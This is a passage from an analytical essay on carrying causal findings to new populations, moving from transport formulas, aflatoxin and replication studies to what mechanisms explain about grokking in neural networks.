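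Interactions in a table also don't show that causes interact in the underlying process. *A Tutorial on Interaction* describes a disease that requires two independent stages, each with a 1% chance of occurring. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second to 5%. Neither exposure changes the other's effect on its stage. The risk of disease is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% with only the first, 0.05% with only the second, and 0.10% with both. Since 0.10% is more than the other three risks combined, some people must fall ill only if they have both exposures. These risks pass one of the strictest statistical tests for a "mechanistic" interaction. The tutorial concludes that we cannot infer the biology directly from such tests.

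### How far few parameters go in real data

Genetics offers some of the best data on this question because researchers can build and measure every combination of a handful of mutations. In *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, Sailer and Harms (2017) simulated five mutations whose effects added up, then passed the totals through a curve that flattened at high values. When they analyzed the results without accounting for the curve, they found interactions among as many as four mutations, although they had put no interactions into the simulation.

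They then examined seven real data sets in which earlier researchers had reported interactions among three or more mutations. Five of the seven had a curved scale. Correcting for the curve helped but did not eliminate these interactions, which still accounted for 2.2% to 31% of the variation, or 12.7% on average.

Park, Metzger and Thornton were more optimistic in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships* (2024). They reanalyzed 20 experiments on proteins, the largest with 160,000 possible variants. Their model included the effects of single amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and of pairs, along with an S-shaped curve to represent the upper and lower limits of measurement. It explained a median of 96% of the variance, and at least 92% in every experiment. Interactions among three amino acids added little.

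Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), whose own experiments were among the 20, dispute this reading in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*. They accept a curve where there is a physical reason for one, such as when mutations alter a protein's binding energy but the experiment measures the fraction of protein bound. But in many of the 20 experiments the measured quantity was already an energy, and they see no biochemical reason to apply a curve to it. In their view, a curve that merely improves the fit can misrepresent the biology. The same question applies to the school example, where the logarithmic scale could have come from an account of the steps or from a hunch.

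A simple model can also explain most of the variance and still predict some combinations badly. In the three-step example, a model that adds up the effects of the three conditions, with no logarithms or interactions, explains 92% of the variance among the eight probabilities. But it predicts 0.049 for the worst cell, where the true value is 0.125. A researcher could use this model to predict typical combinations, but not extreme ones.

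### Carrying an effect to another population

Even a school that knew all eight probabilities would have to know how many of its pupils face each combination of conditions before it could predict its own average. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give a general formula for this kind of calculation, which they call a transport formula. Their example is a randomized trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York City, where people are older on average:

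P∗(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P∗(*z*)

- *x* is the treatment, *y* is the outcome and *z* is the group a person belongs to, here an age group.
- do(*x*) means that researchers set the treatment themselves, as opposed to observing who chose it.
- P refers to the population in the study (Los Angeles), and P∗ to the one where someone wants to use the result (New York).
- P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) is the probability of the outcome in group *z* of the study when researchers assign treatment *x*.
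- P∗(*z*) is the share of New Yorkers who belong to group *z*.
- Σ<sub>*z*</sub> means adding up the results for all groups.

Suppose a drug raises the recovery rate from 60% to 80% among younger people in Los Angeles and from 45% to 50% among older people. If 70% of Angelenos are younger, the overall recovery rate is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71% with the drug and 55.5% without it. If only 40% of New Yorkers are younger, the formula gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 50 = 62% with the drug and 51% without it, so the effect shrinks from 15.5 percentage points to 11. The algebra sheet's average effect reversed in the same way when the share of beginners fell.

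The only New York data the formula uses is the ages of the city's residents. It assumes that effects within each group are the same in both populations, so a younger New Yorker responds to the drug just as a younger Angeleno does. This assumption failed in the second school, where phones made the sheet work less well even for pupils in quiet rooms.

The assumption can fail less obviously when *z* is only a proxy for what matters. Pearl and Bareinboim consider researchers who record people's language skills instead of their age. Suppose half of each city is younger, and the drug adds 20 points for younger people and 5 for older people, so the average effect is 12.5 points in both cities. In Los Angeles, 80% of older people and 20% of younger people have high language skills, so the average gain is 8 points among people with high skills and 17 among everyone else. In New York, younger people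 acquire the skills sooner, and 60% of them score high, which brings the city's total to 70%. The formula now predicts an effect of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 17 = 10.7 points in New York, whereas the unadjusted Los Angeles result of 12.5 would have been correct.

Data on treatment, outcome and language skills would not expose the error. Pearl and Bareinboim show that any such data that fit this process also fit one in which *z* itself shapes the response, although the two processes require different formulas. Researchers therefore need to know *why* the populations differ. The groups' shares before treatment are also the wrong weights if the treatment changes *z*, as a drug might change cholesterol levels. This supports the view that explanations help researchers apply findings to other populations, but the derivations assume knowledge of the mechanisms, which the formula does not help anyone obtain.

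Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, tested the assumption that effects are equal within groups, using data from two large projects in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. The data cover 680 studies of 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they used one site's results to predict the other's, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology. The adjusted 95% prediction intervals contained the other site's result less than 95% of the time, and were sometimes less reliable than unadjusted intervals. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which differences in participants' recorded traits explained less than 10% of the discrepancies between sites.

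These results are discouraging for anyone hoping to rescue behavioral findings by adjusting for demographics. They count less against adjusting for the conditions a mechanism needs. Age and income are mostly traits that surveys collect routinely, and they may be as poor a guide to those conditions as language skills were to age.

Jin and colleagues also found a partial substitute for knowing the mechanism. On a common scale, the unexplained shift between two sites was usually smaller than the shift in recorded traits, so researchers can use differences in those traits to estimate how far a result may move. Intervals built this way were reliable without being excessively wide. However, the laboratories in these projects had all tried to follow the same procedure. Jin and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold when recruitment changes, for example if one study uses university students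 and the next only middle-aged people.

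## Carrying mechanisms to new populations in medicine and psychology

Traits such as age and income poorly predicted how psychological effects varied between sites. Researchers who know the mechanism behind an effect can check whether the new population has the same mechanism, which is more relevant than those traits. Medical researchers often have to reason this way because an experiment on the people concerned would be unethical or take too long.

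### The extrapolator's circle

Suppose a chemical gives rats cancer by damaging their DNA, and we want to know whether it also gives people cancer. We could check whether the same mechanism operates in people, but if we had shown that the chemical damages human DNA and that this damage causes human cancers, we would already have the answer without the rats. The philosopher Daniel Steel discusses this problem, called the extrapolator's circle, in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott asks what justifies the inference without tests in the target population, and why we would study the rats if we had those tests.

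Khosrowi (2019) argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that statistical adjustment can run into the same circle. Suppose an extra month of schooling raises test scores by β + γ*W* points, where *W* is the hours of supplementary teaching a pupil gets each week, β is the effect of the month without any such teaching, and γ is the difference each hour makes. If β = 3 and γ = 2 in the original district, a pupil with one hour a week gains 5 points. In another district, classmates may look down on pupils who need extra teaching. If the loss of confidence lowers γ to −2 there and β is still 3, the same pupil gains only 1 point.

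Researchers can easily measure *W* in the new district and adjust for it, but they would be using γ from the old one. To measure γ reliably in the new district, they would have to vary schooling and supplementary teaching there, and they could measure the effect of schooling directly from that experiment.

### Comparing rats, mice and people

Steel's proposed solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism, step by step, in a population they can experiment on. They then compare it with the mechanism in the target population, but only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. *Models and mechanisms*, a paper that proposes the method for animal research, says it must work despite causally relevant differences between animals and people, and with limited information about people.

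The main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison that mold produces in spoiled food. It causes cancer in rats but apparently not in mice. Liver cancer was more common among people exposed to it, but many of them also carried hepatitis B, a leading cause of the same cancer. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers, so they wanted to know whether people respond to it more like rats or more like mice. They traced the following steps.

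1. Enzymes convert aflatoxin into a reactive product. Mice, rats and people all make the same product, and mice make it faster than rats or people do.
2. Other enzymes can neutralize the product. This works extremely well in mice, but not in rats or people.
3. The remaining product binds to DNA at the base guanine and forms complexes called adducts. Researchers observed this in the liver cells of living rats.
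4. Cells with adducts mutate unusually often, with guanine-cytosine pairs giving way to adenine-thymine pairs. This happened in living rats and in laboratory cultures of bacterial and human cells.
5. Cancer-promoting genes in exposed rats contained the same mutations. Those of unexposed rats did not.

Rats and mice differ at step 2, where people resemble rats, so rats were the better model for people. Someone who had compared only step 1 might have concluded that mice were at the greatest risk.

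Steel also proposes comparing populations only at the latest stage where they are likely to differ, as a shortcut. If aflatoxin damages DNA in human cells, every earlier step must work well enough in people to cause that damage, so researchers don't need to examine each one. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, stress that this shortcut works only if no path bypasses the late stage and differences at earlier stages produce recognizable differences there. They argue that researchers often know too little about a mechanism to confirm either condition.

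The size of an effect is harder to carry over than its existence. Human cells formed more adducts than rat cells, which Trott takes to suggest that the effect in rats is a lower bound for the effect in people. This inference also assumes that a given number of adducts is at least as dangerous in a person as in a rat. Trott also notes that the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, so the dish may account for some of the difference.

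Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. They argue that every comparison relied on a study of human material, which made the rodents redundant. This goes too far, because cells in a dish can mutate but can't develop liver cancer. Researchers needed the rats to connect the mutations to cancer in a living body. Howick and colleagues are right, though, that the studies of human material did not measure clinical outcomes. The inference from mutation to cancer in people still depended on analogy with rats and on the population studies, in which the link between aflatoxin and liver cancer persisted after researchers accounted for hepatitis B.

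### Policies that nobody has tried

Those population studies are central to Khosrowi's objection. People had already eaten aflatoxin and some had developed cancer, so the task was to decide whether the aflatoxin had caused the cancer. Khosrowi calls this attributive extrapolation. Policymakers usually face predictive extrapolation, where neither the policy nor its effects have yet occurred in the target population.

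Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country, and a government wants to know whether they would reduce it in another. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and some people may use them for fishing instead. In comparative process tracing, researchers would check whether households with more nets hang more of them, and whether those households have less malaria. But if nobody has received a net, every household has zero nets and zero hung nets, so researchers cannot tell from the data whether one depends on the other. They could create variation by handing out nets, but they would then be measuring the effect that the government hoped to predict.

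This is a serious limitation for economists, who prefer to work with statistical data from the target population, but some checks are still possible. Khosrowi suggests catching local mosquitoes and testing whether the insecticide kills them. Researchers could also ask people what they would do with a free net. The answers may be wrong or strategic, and researchers couldn't use them to tell how much malaria the nets would prevent. But they could learn, before distributing any nets, that people plan to fish with them.

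A policy may also change the mechanism that researchers have just checked. Trott recounts Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first, rich and poor villagers both benefited. But farmers now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire laborers. Wages fell, and landowners stopped giving the feasts and bonuses with which they had secured labor for future harvests. A mechanistic account of the village economy that was accurate before the project would have become inaccurate because of it, for much the same reason that Cronbach gave for the decay of effects.

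### Antiarrhythmic drugs and other surprises

Howick and colleagues give four reasons to distrust using mechanisms to carry results to new populations. Besides the circle, they argue that accounts of mechanisms are often incomplete, that laboratory findings about mechanisms may not hold outside the laboratory, and that mechanisms sometimes do the opposite of what they usually do.

Howick and colleagues' main example of an incomplete account is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. After a heart attack, some patients have extra heartbeats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and doctors associated these with sudden death. Certain drugs were supposed to reduce the extra beats, so it seemed that they would save lives. Howick and colleagues report that the trial randomly assigned 1,827 patients to one of three drugs (encainide, flecainide or moricizine) or to a placebo.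 Ten months later, 4.5% of those on encainide or flecainide had died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest, compared with 1.2% of those on placebo, a difference of about one additional death for every 30 patients treated.

The drugs had activated a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected. As with the pupils who learned a method from classmates, explaining one pathway was not enough because a second one also affected the outcome. An account of how the drugs suppressed extra heartbeats, however detailed, might not have revealed the danger.

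CAST is weaker evidence about extrapolation in the strict sense, where a benefit measured in one group of patients is expected in another. Doctors had inferred the benefit from a mechanism without measuring it. The trial is a strong argument against substituting a mechanistic account for a measured effect, but it doesn't show whether such an account helps once researchers have measured the effect somewhere.

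In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St. John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down about half of all known drugs, including many steroids. This suggests that people who take it should have lower levels of certain steroid hormones, but a clinical study found no such reduction, presumably because the body compensated. The herb's effect on the enzymes was real, but its consequences depended on conditions that the laboratory had excluded, so Cronbach's problem can also arise with the parts of a mechanism.

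Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically. Epilepsy drugs can cause seizures, antidepressants can worsen depression and antiarrhythmic drugs can cause arrhythmias. One could reply that an undiscovered mechanism explains each exception, but Howick and colleagues answer that this assumes a deterministic world, which needs its own argument. The dispute makes little difference to a doctor choosing a drug today, but it matters a great deal for the predicted-variation version of the reply to Cronbach, because no theory could predict when a truly irregular mechanism will behave paradoxically.

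### The same food in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

A nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu gave young children and their mothers extra food, along with health care, deworming and advice. Independent surveys found that severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A second phase was similarly successful, with a fall of 44% over five years by a more conservative estimate. Bangladesh then introduced a similar program, and independent reviewers found little reason to believe it had any effect.

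Children in the two places probably responded to food in much the same way, but families in Bangladesh often gave the supplied food to other household members or used it in place of meals that mothers and children would have eaten anyway. The program also directed its advice at mothers, but in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and in many joint households the mother-in-law decided what women and children ate.

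The fixed-mechanism version would be correct about digestion but still give the wrong forecast, because the effect also required a series of social steps before any child ate the food. The failed steps were easy to check, though. A planner who had written down how the food was supposed to reach a child could have asked who shops and who decides what children eat, which is the kind of help expected under the re-test version. But evaluators identified these steps only after the program had failed, so the case doesn't show that planners would have thought to ask.

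Howick and colleagues doubt that knowing about the mothers-in-law would have been enough. They imagine consultants telling the program to deliver food directly to mothers, which makes husbands and mothers-in-law resentful and abusive. The scenario is hypothetical, and it counts no more against mechanistic reasoning than against any other basis for a policy. But it illustrates that a fix based on one known mechanism is itself a new intervention and may set off other mechanisms.

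### When mechanisms help

Howick and colleagues concede that some mechanisms are well enough understood to guide treatment. Aspirin helps after a stroke caused by a blocked artery but may do harm after one caused by a burst artery. A brain scan shows which type a patient has had, so doctors can decide whether the results of an aspirin trial apply to that patient before giving any aspirin. This avoids the circle because the scan identifies the type of stroke without measuring the drug's effect.

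Howick and colleagues also discuss benoxaprofen, a drug that worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients once it was in general use. The liver breaks the drug down, and frail elderly people have reduced liver function. Howick and colleagues say that doctors should have suspected the danger. They may be right, but they are judging with hindsight, and the doctors who prescribed the drug had access to the same knowledge of physiology.

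Pérez-González and Iranzo distinguish between using mechanisms to support an extrapolation and using them to block one. To support it, researchers must establish that the mechanisms in the two populations are alike at nearly every stage where they might differ, and that no unknown mechanism masks the result. For example, extra exercise leads to weight loss in a military unit with regulated meals. Among people who choose their own meals, exercise burns calories in the same way but also stimulates appetite, so they may even gain weight. To block an extrapolation, researchers need to find only one relevant difference. They would be wrong to block it only if a hidden mechanism exactly cancelled that difference, which Pérez-González and Iranzo consider very unlikely.

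The record fits this asymmetry. Mechanisms supported extrapolating from animals to people for aflatoxin and for the role of a cholesterol-rich diet in hardening of the arteries, which researchers had studied in rabbits. But Steel looked for a comparable success in the social sciences and found none. In the Bangladeshi program, which defenders of mechanisms often cite, a difference should have blocked an extrapolation.

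A warning is also weaker than a prediction. It means that evidence from one population no longer justifies a conclusion about another, though the effect may still be there. Two populations always differ somewhere, so much depends on which differences count as relevant. Human cells formed more adducts than rat cells, yet the rat was still the right guide to whether aflatoxin is dangerous, and treating every mechanistic difference as a reason to stop would have meant discarding a correct inference.

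### Whether psychologists have predicted moderators

The medical and policy cases are mostly stories told after the fact. Psychology offers more systematic evidence because large replication projects let researchers compare many effects at once. In the best-known project, *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published studies. Results were statistically significant in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The average effect was half its original size.

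One explanation is that the effects were real but depended on conditions that had changed. Van Bavel, Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Contextual sensitivity in scientific reproducibility* by having psychologists rate how much each of the 100 topics was likely to depend on context. In an example quoted in NCSE's *Scientific Study Proves Scientific Studies Can't Prove Anything*, Van Bavel said that whether African Americans feel reassured by an advertisement for a "color-blind" workplace probably depends on whether the study takes place in Alabama in the 1960s or Atlanta in the 2000s, while how people perceive the shapes and colors of abstract objects probably doesn't. Studies of topics rated more context-dependent were less likely to replicate. The correlation was −0.23, so the ratings accounted for about 5% of the variation in replication success.

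Even this modest association may reflect differences between fields. Inbar, in *The association between "contextual dependence" and replicability in psychology may be spurious*, divided the studies into 43 from cognitive psychology and 57 from social and personality psychology. By the standard that Van Bavel and colleagues used, 53% of the cognitive studies replicated but only 28% of the others. Raters also considered the cognitive studies much less dependent on context. Within each field the association nearly disappeared, with correlations of −0.04 and −0.08. Inbar compares the original result to finding that people with beards are taller, without considering that most of them are men.

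Inbar accepts that sensitivity to context may be why cognitive studies replicate more often. But the fields also differ in their methods (cognitive psychologists more often test the same person under every condition, for example), and the data cannot separate the effects of these differences from those of context. The raters also judged only how much context would matter, without predicting which condition would change the effect or in which direction. A strong correlation would therefore have shown that psychologists recognize fragile effects, which is a weaker claim than the predicted-variation version.

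Kunert (2016), in *Internal conceptual replications do not increase independent replication success*, tested the explanation in another way. Some of the original papers had already demonstrated their effect more than once, usually with a different procedure each time. If hidden moderators cause replications to fail, an effect that survived those changes should be fairly robust, and should also survive an independent replication that closely follows the original procedure. If the original results came from questionable research practices, a second success in the same paper adds little evidence for the effect. For example, a researcher who keeps checking the data and stops as soon as the result is significant can raise each experiment's false-positive rate from 5% to between 22% and 29%.

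| Effect in the original paper | Successful independent replications |
|---|---|
| Shown more than once | 12 of 42 (29%) |
| Shown once | 22 of 54 (41%) |

Effects that the original authors had shown more than once did no better than effects they had shown only once. Kunert calculated that the data were almost nine times as likely if repetition made no difference as if it helped. Effects shrank by the same average amount in both groups. But the sample is small, so repetition might still have raised the odds of success by about a third.

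The test can miss some moderators, though, because the experiments in a single paper often share a laboratory, a city and a pool of students, even when their procedures differ. An effect could survive several changes of procedure and still depend on something about that city. Kunert replies that unknown moderators act more or less at random, so larger changes of any kind should reveal more of them. That seems reasonable for moderators such as the wording of a question, but not for those that vary only between places.

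Ten of the replications come closer to testing named moderators. The original authors had objected to the designs before anyone collected data, and only one of the ten gave a significant result. *Many Labs 5* revisited these studies to find out whether expert review of the designs in advance would raise the success rate, and pooled each original study with three replication attempts. The largest of the ten pooled correlations was 0.15, smaller than the smallest original correlation, 0.19. If the original authors had correctly identified why their effects would disappear, designs that met their objections should have produced at least some effects close to their original size.

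Differences between places have also turned out smaller than many psychologists expected. Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018), in *Many labs 2*, repeated 28 findings with 15,305 participants from 36 countries and territories, and found that effect sizes varied more from one finding to another than from one sample or place to another. But an effect that is zero everywhere cannot vary between places, and most participants in such projects are students from rich countries. Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, also question whether such projects could have detected cultural differences.

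These results complicate both Cronbach's argument and the reply to it. A finding that was never true cannot decay, and it has no moderators for a theory to predict. Some of the apparent decay in psychology is probably the correction of old errors.

The most direct test would have psychologists write down their forecasts before the data exist. Schmidt, Silverstein and Chartier, in *Researcher Predictions of Effect Generalizability Across Global Samples*, knew of only one earlier study of this kind, by Delios and colleagues, who asked researchers whether findings from management research would hold in data from other periods. On average the forecasters expected 57% to hold, and 55% did, but someone who knew only how often such findings fail to hold could have matched that average. The forecasters were much worse at predicting which findings would hold. The correlation between average forecast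 and outcome was 0.26 across 24 cases, which could easily be chance.

Schmidt and colleagues designed a larger test around four international projects, with about 100 researchers making forecasts for each. Every forecaster estimates how likely the main effect is to appear and how large it will be among students and among other residents in ten countries, and judges which traits will moderate it. In the first project, which tests whether people feel happier after moral experiences than after immoral ones, the candidate traits include gender, religiosity and belief in an afterlife. Chambers (2023), in *Can psychology researchers predict which effects will generalise across cultures?*, announced that the protocol had passed peer review before data collection. No final results appear to have been published by early December 2026.

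Chambers suggests that correctly forecasting moderators would indicate a deeper understanding of why effects generalize. It might, but a forecaster who has seen religiosity matter in many earlier studies could predict that it will matter again without any theory, so these forecasts also need to be compared with those of a purely statistical model.

### What is different about neural networks

Researchers can read every part of a trained neural network, so they don't need a stand-in for it, as they do when they use cells in a dish in place of a living liver. They can also check Steel's requirement that no path bypass the stage they compare. In a transformer, a single attention head rarely meets this requirement because information can flow around the head, but the full set of numbers that one layer passes to the next meets it because everything later layers compute depends on those numbers.

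Even with access to every number in a network, researchers could trace one circuit correctly and overlook another that changes the outcome, much as doctors overlooked what else the antiarrhythmic drugs did. The circle also takes a different form with a trained network, because measuring a behavior is often easier than finding its mechanism. Comparing mechanisms is therefore most useful for behavior that is rare, dangerous to provoke or dependent on inputs that nobody has thought to try.

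A model that nobody has trained yet has no weights to inspect. Pérez-González and Iranzo point out that target populations in medicine and policy sometimes don't exist yet either, such as the future children a nutrition policy is meant for. But those children will digest food much as today's do, while a network trained from scratch starts with none of its predecessor's weights. Before training, researchers know only the architecture, the data and the training procedure. To base a forecast on mechanisms, they must therefore first predict which mechanism these will produce.

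## Moderators named by accounts of grokking, attention sinks and emergent misalignment

Researchers have sometimes predicted which mechanism a training run will produce before they could inspect the finished network. The most detailed attempt concerns grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones.

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2021, using small arithmetic tasks. The most common task is modular addition, where the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 20 gives 7, and there are 113² = 12,769 possible questions. Researchers train the network on some of them and test it on the rest. It soon answers every training question correctly while doing no better than chance on the test questions. Then, after many more training steps, its test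 accuracy climbs to 100%. This late improvement is odd because the network has almost no training errors left to correct.

### Two circuits under weight decay

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a network that groks addition develops two kinds of circuit. A memorizing circuit stores the answers to the training questions, while a generalizing circuit works out the sum. The network learns the memorizing circuit quickly and the generalizing one slowly. Both answer the training questions correctly, so accuracy alone can't explain why the generalizing circuit replaces the memorizing one. The paper attributes the replacement to weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

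The network gives each possible answer a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If *z<sub>i</sub>* is the logit of answer *i*, its probability is e<sup>*z<sub>i</sub>*</sup> divided by the sum of e<sup>*z<sub>j</sub>*</sup> over all the answers. Training raises the probability of the correct answer. Once the correct answer has the highest logit for every training question, doubling all the logits raises those probabilities further, so training keeps making the weights larger, while weight decay makes them smaller. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights, and a network can lower its total loss by relying more on the more efficient circuit.

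To see how much more, let *g* and *m* be the strengths of the generalizing and memorizing circuits. On the training questions only the total *g* + *m* matters. Let *P<sub>G</sub>* and *P<sub>M</sub>* be the size of the weights that each circuit needs at strength 1 (the square root of the sum of their squares). In the model that Varma and colleagues use, the cost of weight decay is

(α/2) × (*g*<sup>2/κ</sup> *P<sub>G</sub>*² + *m*<sup>2/κ</sup> *P<sub>M</sub>*²)

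Here α is the strength of weight decay, and κ describes how fast a circuit's output grows with its weights (doubling all the weights multiplies the output by 2<sup>κ</sup>). If κ is less than 2, the cheapest way to reach a given total is

*g*/*m* = (*P<sub>M</sub>*/*P<sub>G</sub>*)<sup>2κ/(2−κ)</sup>

In one simulation, κ is 1.2 and the memorizing circuit needs weights twice as large as the generalizing circuit's. The exponent is then 3, so the generalizing circuit should end up 2³ = 8 times as strong. If κ is 2 or more, the more efficient circuit takes over completely.

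*P<sub>M</sub>* grows with the training dataset, because every additional example is one more answer to memorize. *P<sub>G</sub>* stays the same, because the generalizing circuit already answers the new example correctly. With only a handful of examples, memorizing is presumably more efficient, so there should be a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. Networks trained on more data than that should eventually generalize, and those trained on less should go on memorizing. Since α does not appear in the formula for *g*/*m*, the critical size should not depend on how strong weight decay is, as long as there is some.

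Power and colleagues had already found that grokking takes far longer with less data, so dataset size was not a new moderator. The account was more informative about networks that had already grokked and about weight decay. It implied that weight decay would not affect the critical dataset size, although such an effect was plausible.

### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

Varma and colleagues first tested the assumption about efficiency. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized, and others on so much data that nearly all of the output came from the generalizing circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency also varied considerably between seeds, and the most efficient memorizing circuits were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

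They then took networks that had learned modular addition from the full set of questions and continued training them on a small subset. When the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy dropped sharply from nearly perfect to nearly zero, a reversal they call ungrokking. This threshold was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. In most of the nine other tasks they tried, weight decay strength again made no difference to where accuracy fell.

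This result strongly supports the account. Someone who knew only the earlier findings might have expected too little data to prevent grokking, but not to make a network lose an ability it already had. Networks often forget old skills when they learn new material, but these networks were given none. Varma and colleagues knew of no earlier report of ungrokking. However, they published the prediction and the result together, so outsiders can't confirm which came first.

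Varma and colleagues also predicted, less firmly, that a network trained on close to the critical number of examples might end up with both circuits at similar strength and get a middling test score, which they call semi-grokking. The formula predicts this if κ is below 2 but not if it is higher. Their theory doesn't establish which is true of real networks, so they say it does not strictly imply semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, and at least six clearly finished with middling scores, one of them 83%. Many others stayed at a middling score for millions of passes through the data before generalizing fully, and the researchers guess that many of the six or so would have done the same with more training.

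The critical size is also less definite than the derivation suggests, and Varma and colleagues themselves call it "an oversimplified concept". A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 examples reached a test accuracy of around 70%, but networks that had already grokked still scored that high after further training on only 800 to 1,000. The outcome depends on the network's state when training begins as well as on which circuit is more efficient.

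Other researchers have found a similar threshold. In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024), a network trained on modular addition needed about 3,500 steps to generalize at the critical dataset size but only about 500 with plenty of data, and it never generalized with too little. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger networks have a smaller critical dataset size. The two-circuit account is compatible with this because network size may affect each circuit's efficiency differently, but its derivation does not imply that the threshold should fall as networks grow.

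Weight decay strength also strongly affects whether a network groks within a limited amount of computing time. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained tiny networks on addition modulo 10, using 80% of the possible questions. The share that grokked was 20% without weight decay, 27% at a strength of 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. These figures don't contradict the ungrokking result, which concerned the dataset size at which accuracy falls after long training. But a researcher who remembered that result only as "weight decay strength doesn't matter" would wrongly expect these networks to grok equally often at every strength.

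*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) explains part of this pattern. It predicts that the time to generalize is inversely proportional to the product of the learning rate and the strength of weight decay, which sets how much each training step shrinks the weights. Doubling either setting should therefore halve the time. Results from an 84-by-90 grid of the two settings matched this prediction. The theory also implies that weight decay above a critical strength prevents generalization, and that still stronger weight decay prevents the network from fitting even its training data. The formula for *g*/*m* does not predict these failures because it compares the circuits at a fixed total strength, whereas very strong weight decay suppresses both.

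### Grokking without weight decay

Before Varma and colleagues proposed their explanation, Power and colleagues and others had seen networks grok without any weight decay, although more slowly. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their explanation and conclude that it is incomplete, but not wrong. They suggest that gradient descent, the usual training method, itself favors efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

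*Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a small network, trained on addition modulo 23 without weight decay, grokked while its weights grew. On their account, the network first fits the training data "lazily", by reweighting its initial features while barely changing them, and generalizes later, once it has learned better features. The delay should therefore depend on how lazy training is, how poorly the initial features suit the task, and whether there is enough data for the network to generalize eventually but not immediately.

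Earlier researchers had noticed that networks with large initial weights were more prone to grokking. Kumar and colleagues argued that large weights matter only because they make training lazy. This implied a new moderator, the scale of the network's output, since multiplying the output by a large number should have the same effect. It did, and multiplying by a small number made grokking disappear. The same adjustment worked on a one-layer transformer and on a network that classified handwritten digits.

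Their main examples used squared error, however, while Varma and colleagues had used cross-entropy, the standard error measure for classification (minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability). With cross-entropy, networks often fail to grok without weight decay. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) traced many of these failures to rounding.

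Once a network has memorized its training data, it can keep lowering the error by scaling up its logits, without changing any answers. In the usual 32-bit format, computers round the sum of 1 and anything smaller than 2<sup>−23</sup> to exactly 1. When a wrong answer's logit is about 16 below the correct one, its term in the softmax sum is e<sup>−16</sup> times the correct answer's, which is small enough to be lost in rounding. Once this happens to every wrong answer, the computer calculates an error of exactly zero, and the correct answer no longer contributes to learning. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse.

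Several experiments tested this explanation. Networks that used 64-bit numbers in the softmax learned for longer before they stalled. Replacing softmax with a function that grows less steeply allowed networks to grok without weight decay, even as their weights grew. Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights eliminated the delay in generalization, and one network reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. On this view, weight decay helps mainly by counteracting the growth that leads to rounding errors.

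The experiments also showed a higher-order interaction of the kind that discouraged Cronbach. Without weight decay, the effect of dataset size on whether a network generalizes depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Few people would have listed the number of bits in the softmax among the conditions that might affect how a network learns addition. It became an obvious variable to test only after someone had an explanation that involved rounding.

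Kumar and Prieto show that grokking requires neither weight decay nor shrinking weights, but they do not show that efficiency is irrelevant. Efficiency depends on how large the logits are relative to the weights, and this ratio can improve while the weights grow. Prieto and colleagues cite proofs that, in many networks, gradient descent keeps widening the gap between correct and incorrect logits relative to the size of the weights, as long as rounding does not interfere. This is very close to the extra effect that Varma and colleagues suspected. Rounding errors also do not obviously explain why removing training data should make a network ungrok.

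Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, go further and describe their experiments as refuting the link to weight decay. They trained one network on arithmetic modulo 113 and used its output probabilities to help train another on arithmetic modulo 107. The second network generalized from only 20% of the possible questions, even without weight decay. Networks trained without the first network's help failed to generalize from 20%, which Singh and colleagues place below the critical threshold of about 25%. But they trained for at most 30,000 passes through the data. One of the networks that Varma and colleagues trained on 12% of the questions generalized fully after about 18 million passes. The 25% threshold may therefore depend more on the length of training than on which circuit is more efficient. The first network's probabilities also contain information that the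 correct answers alone do not.

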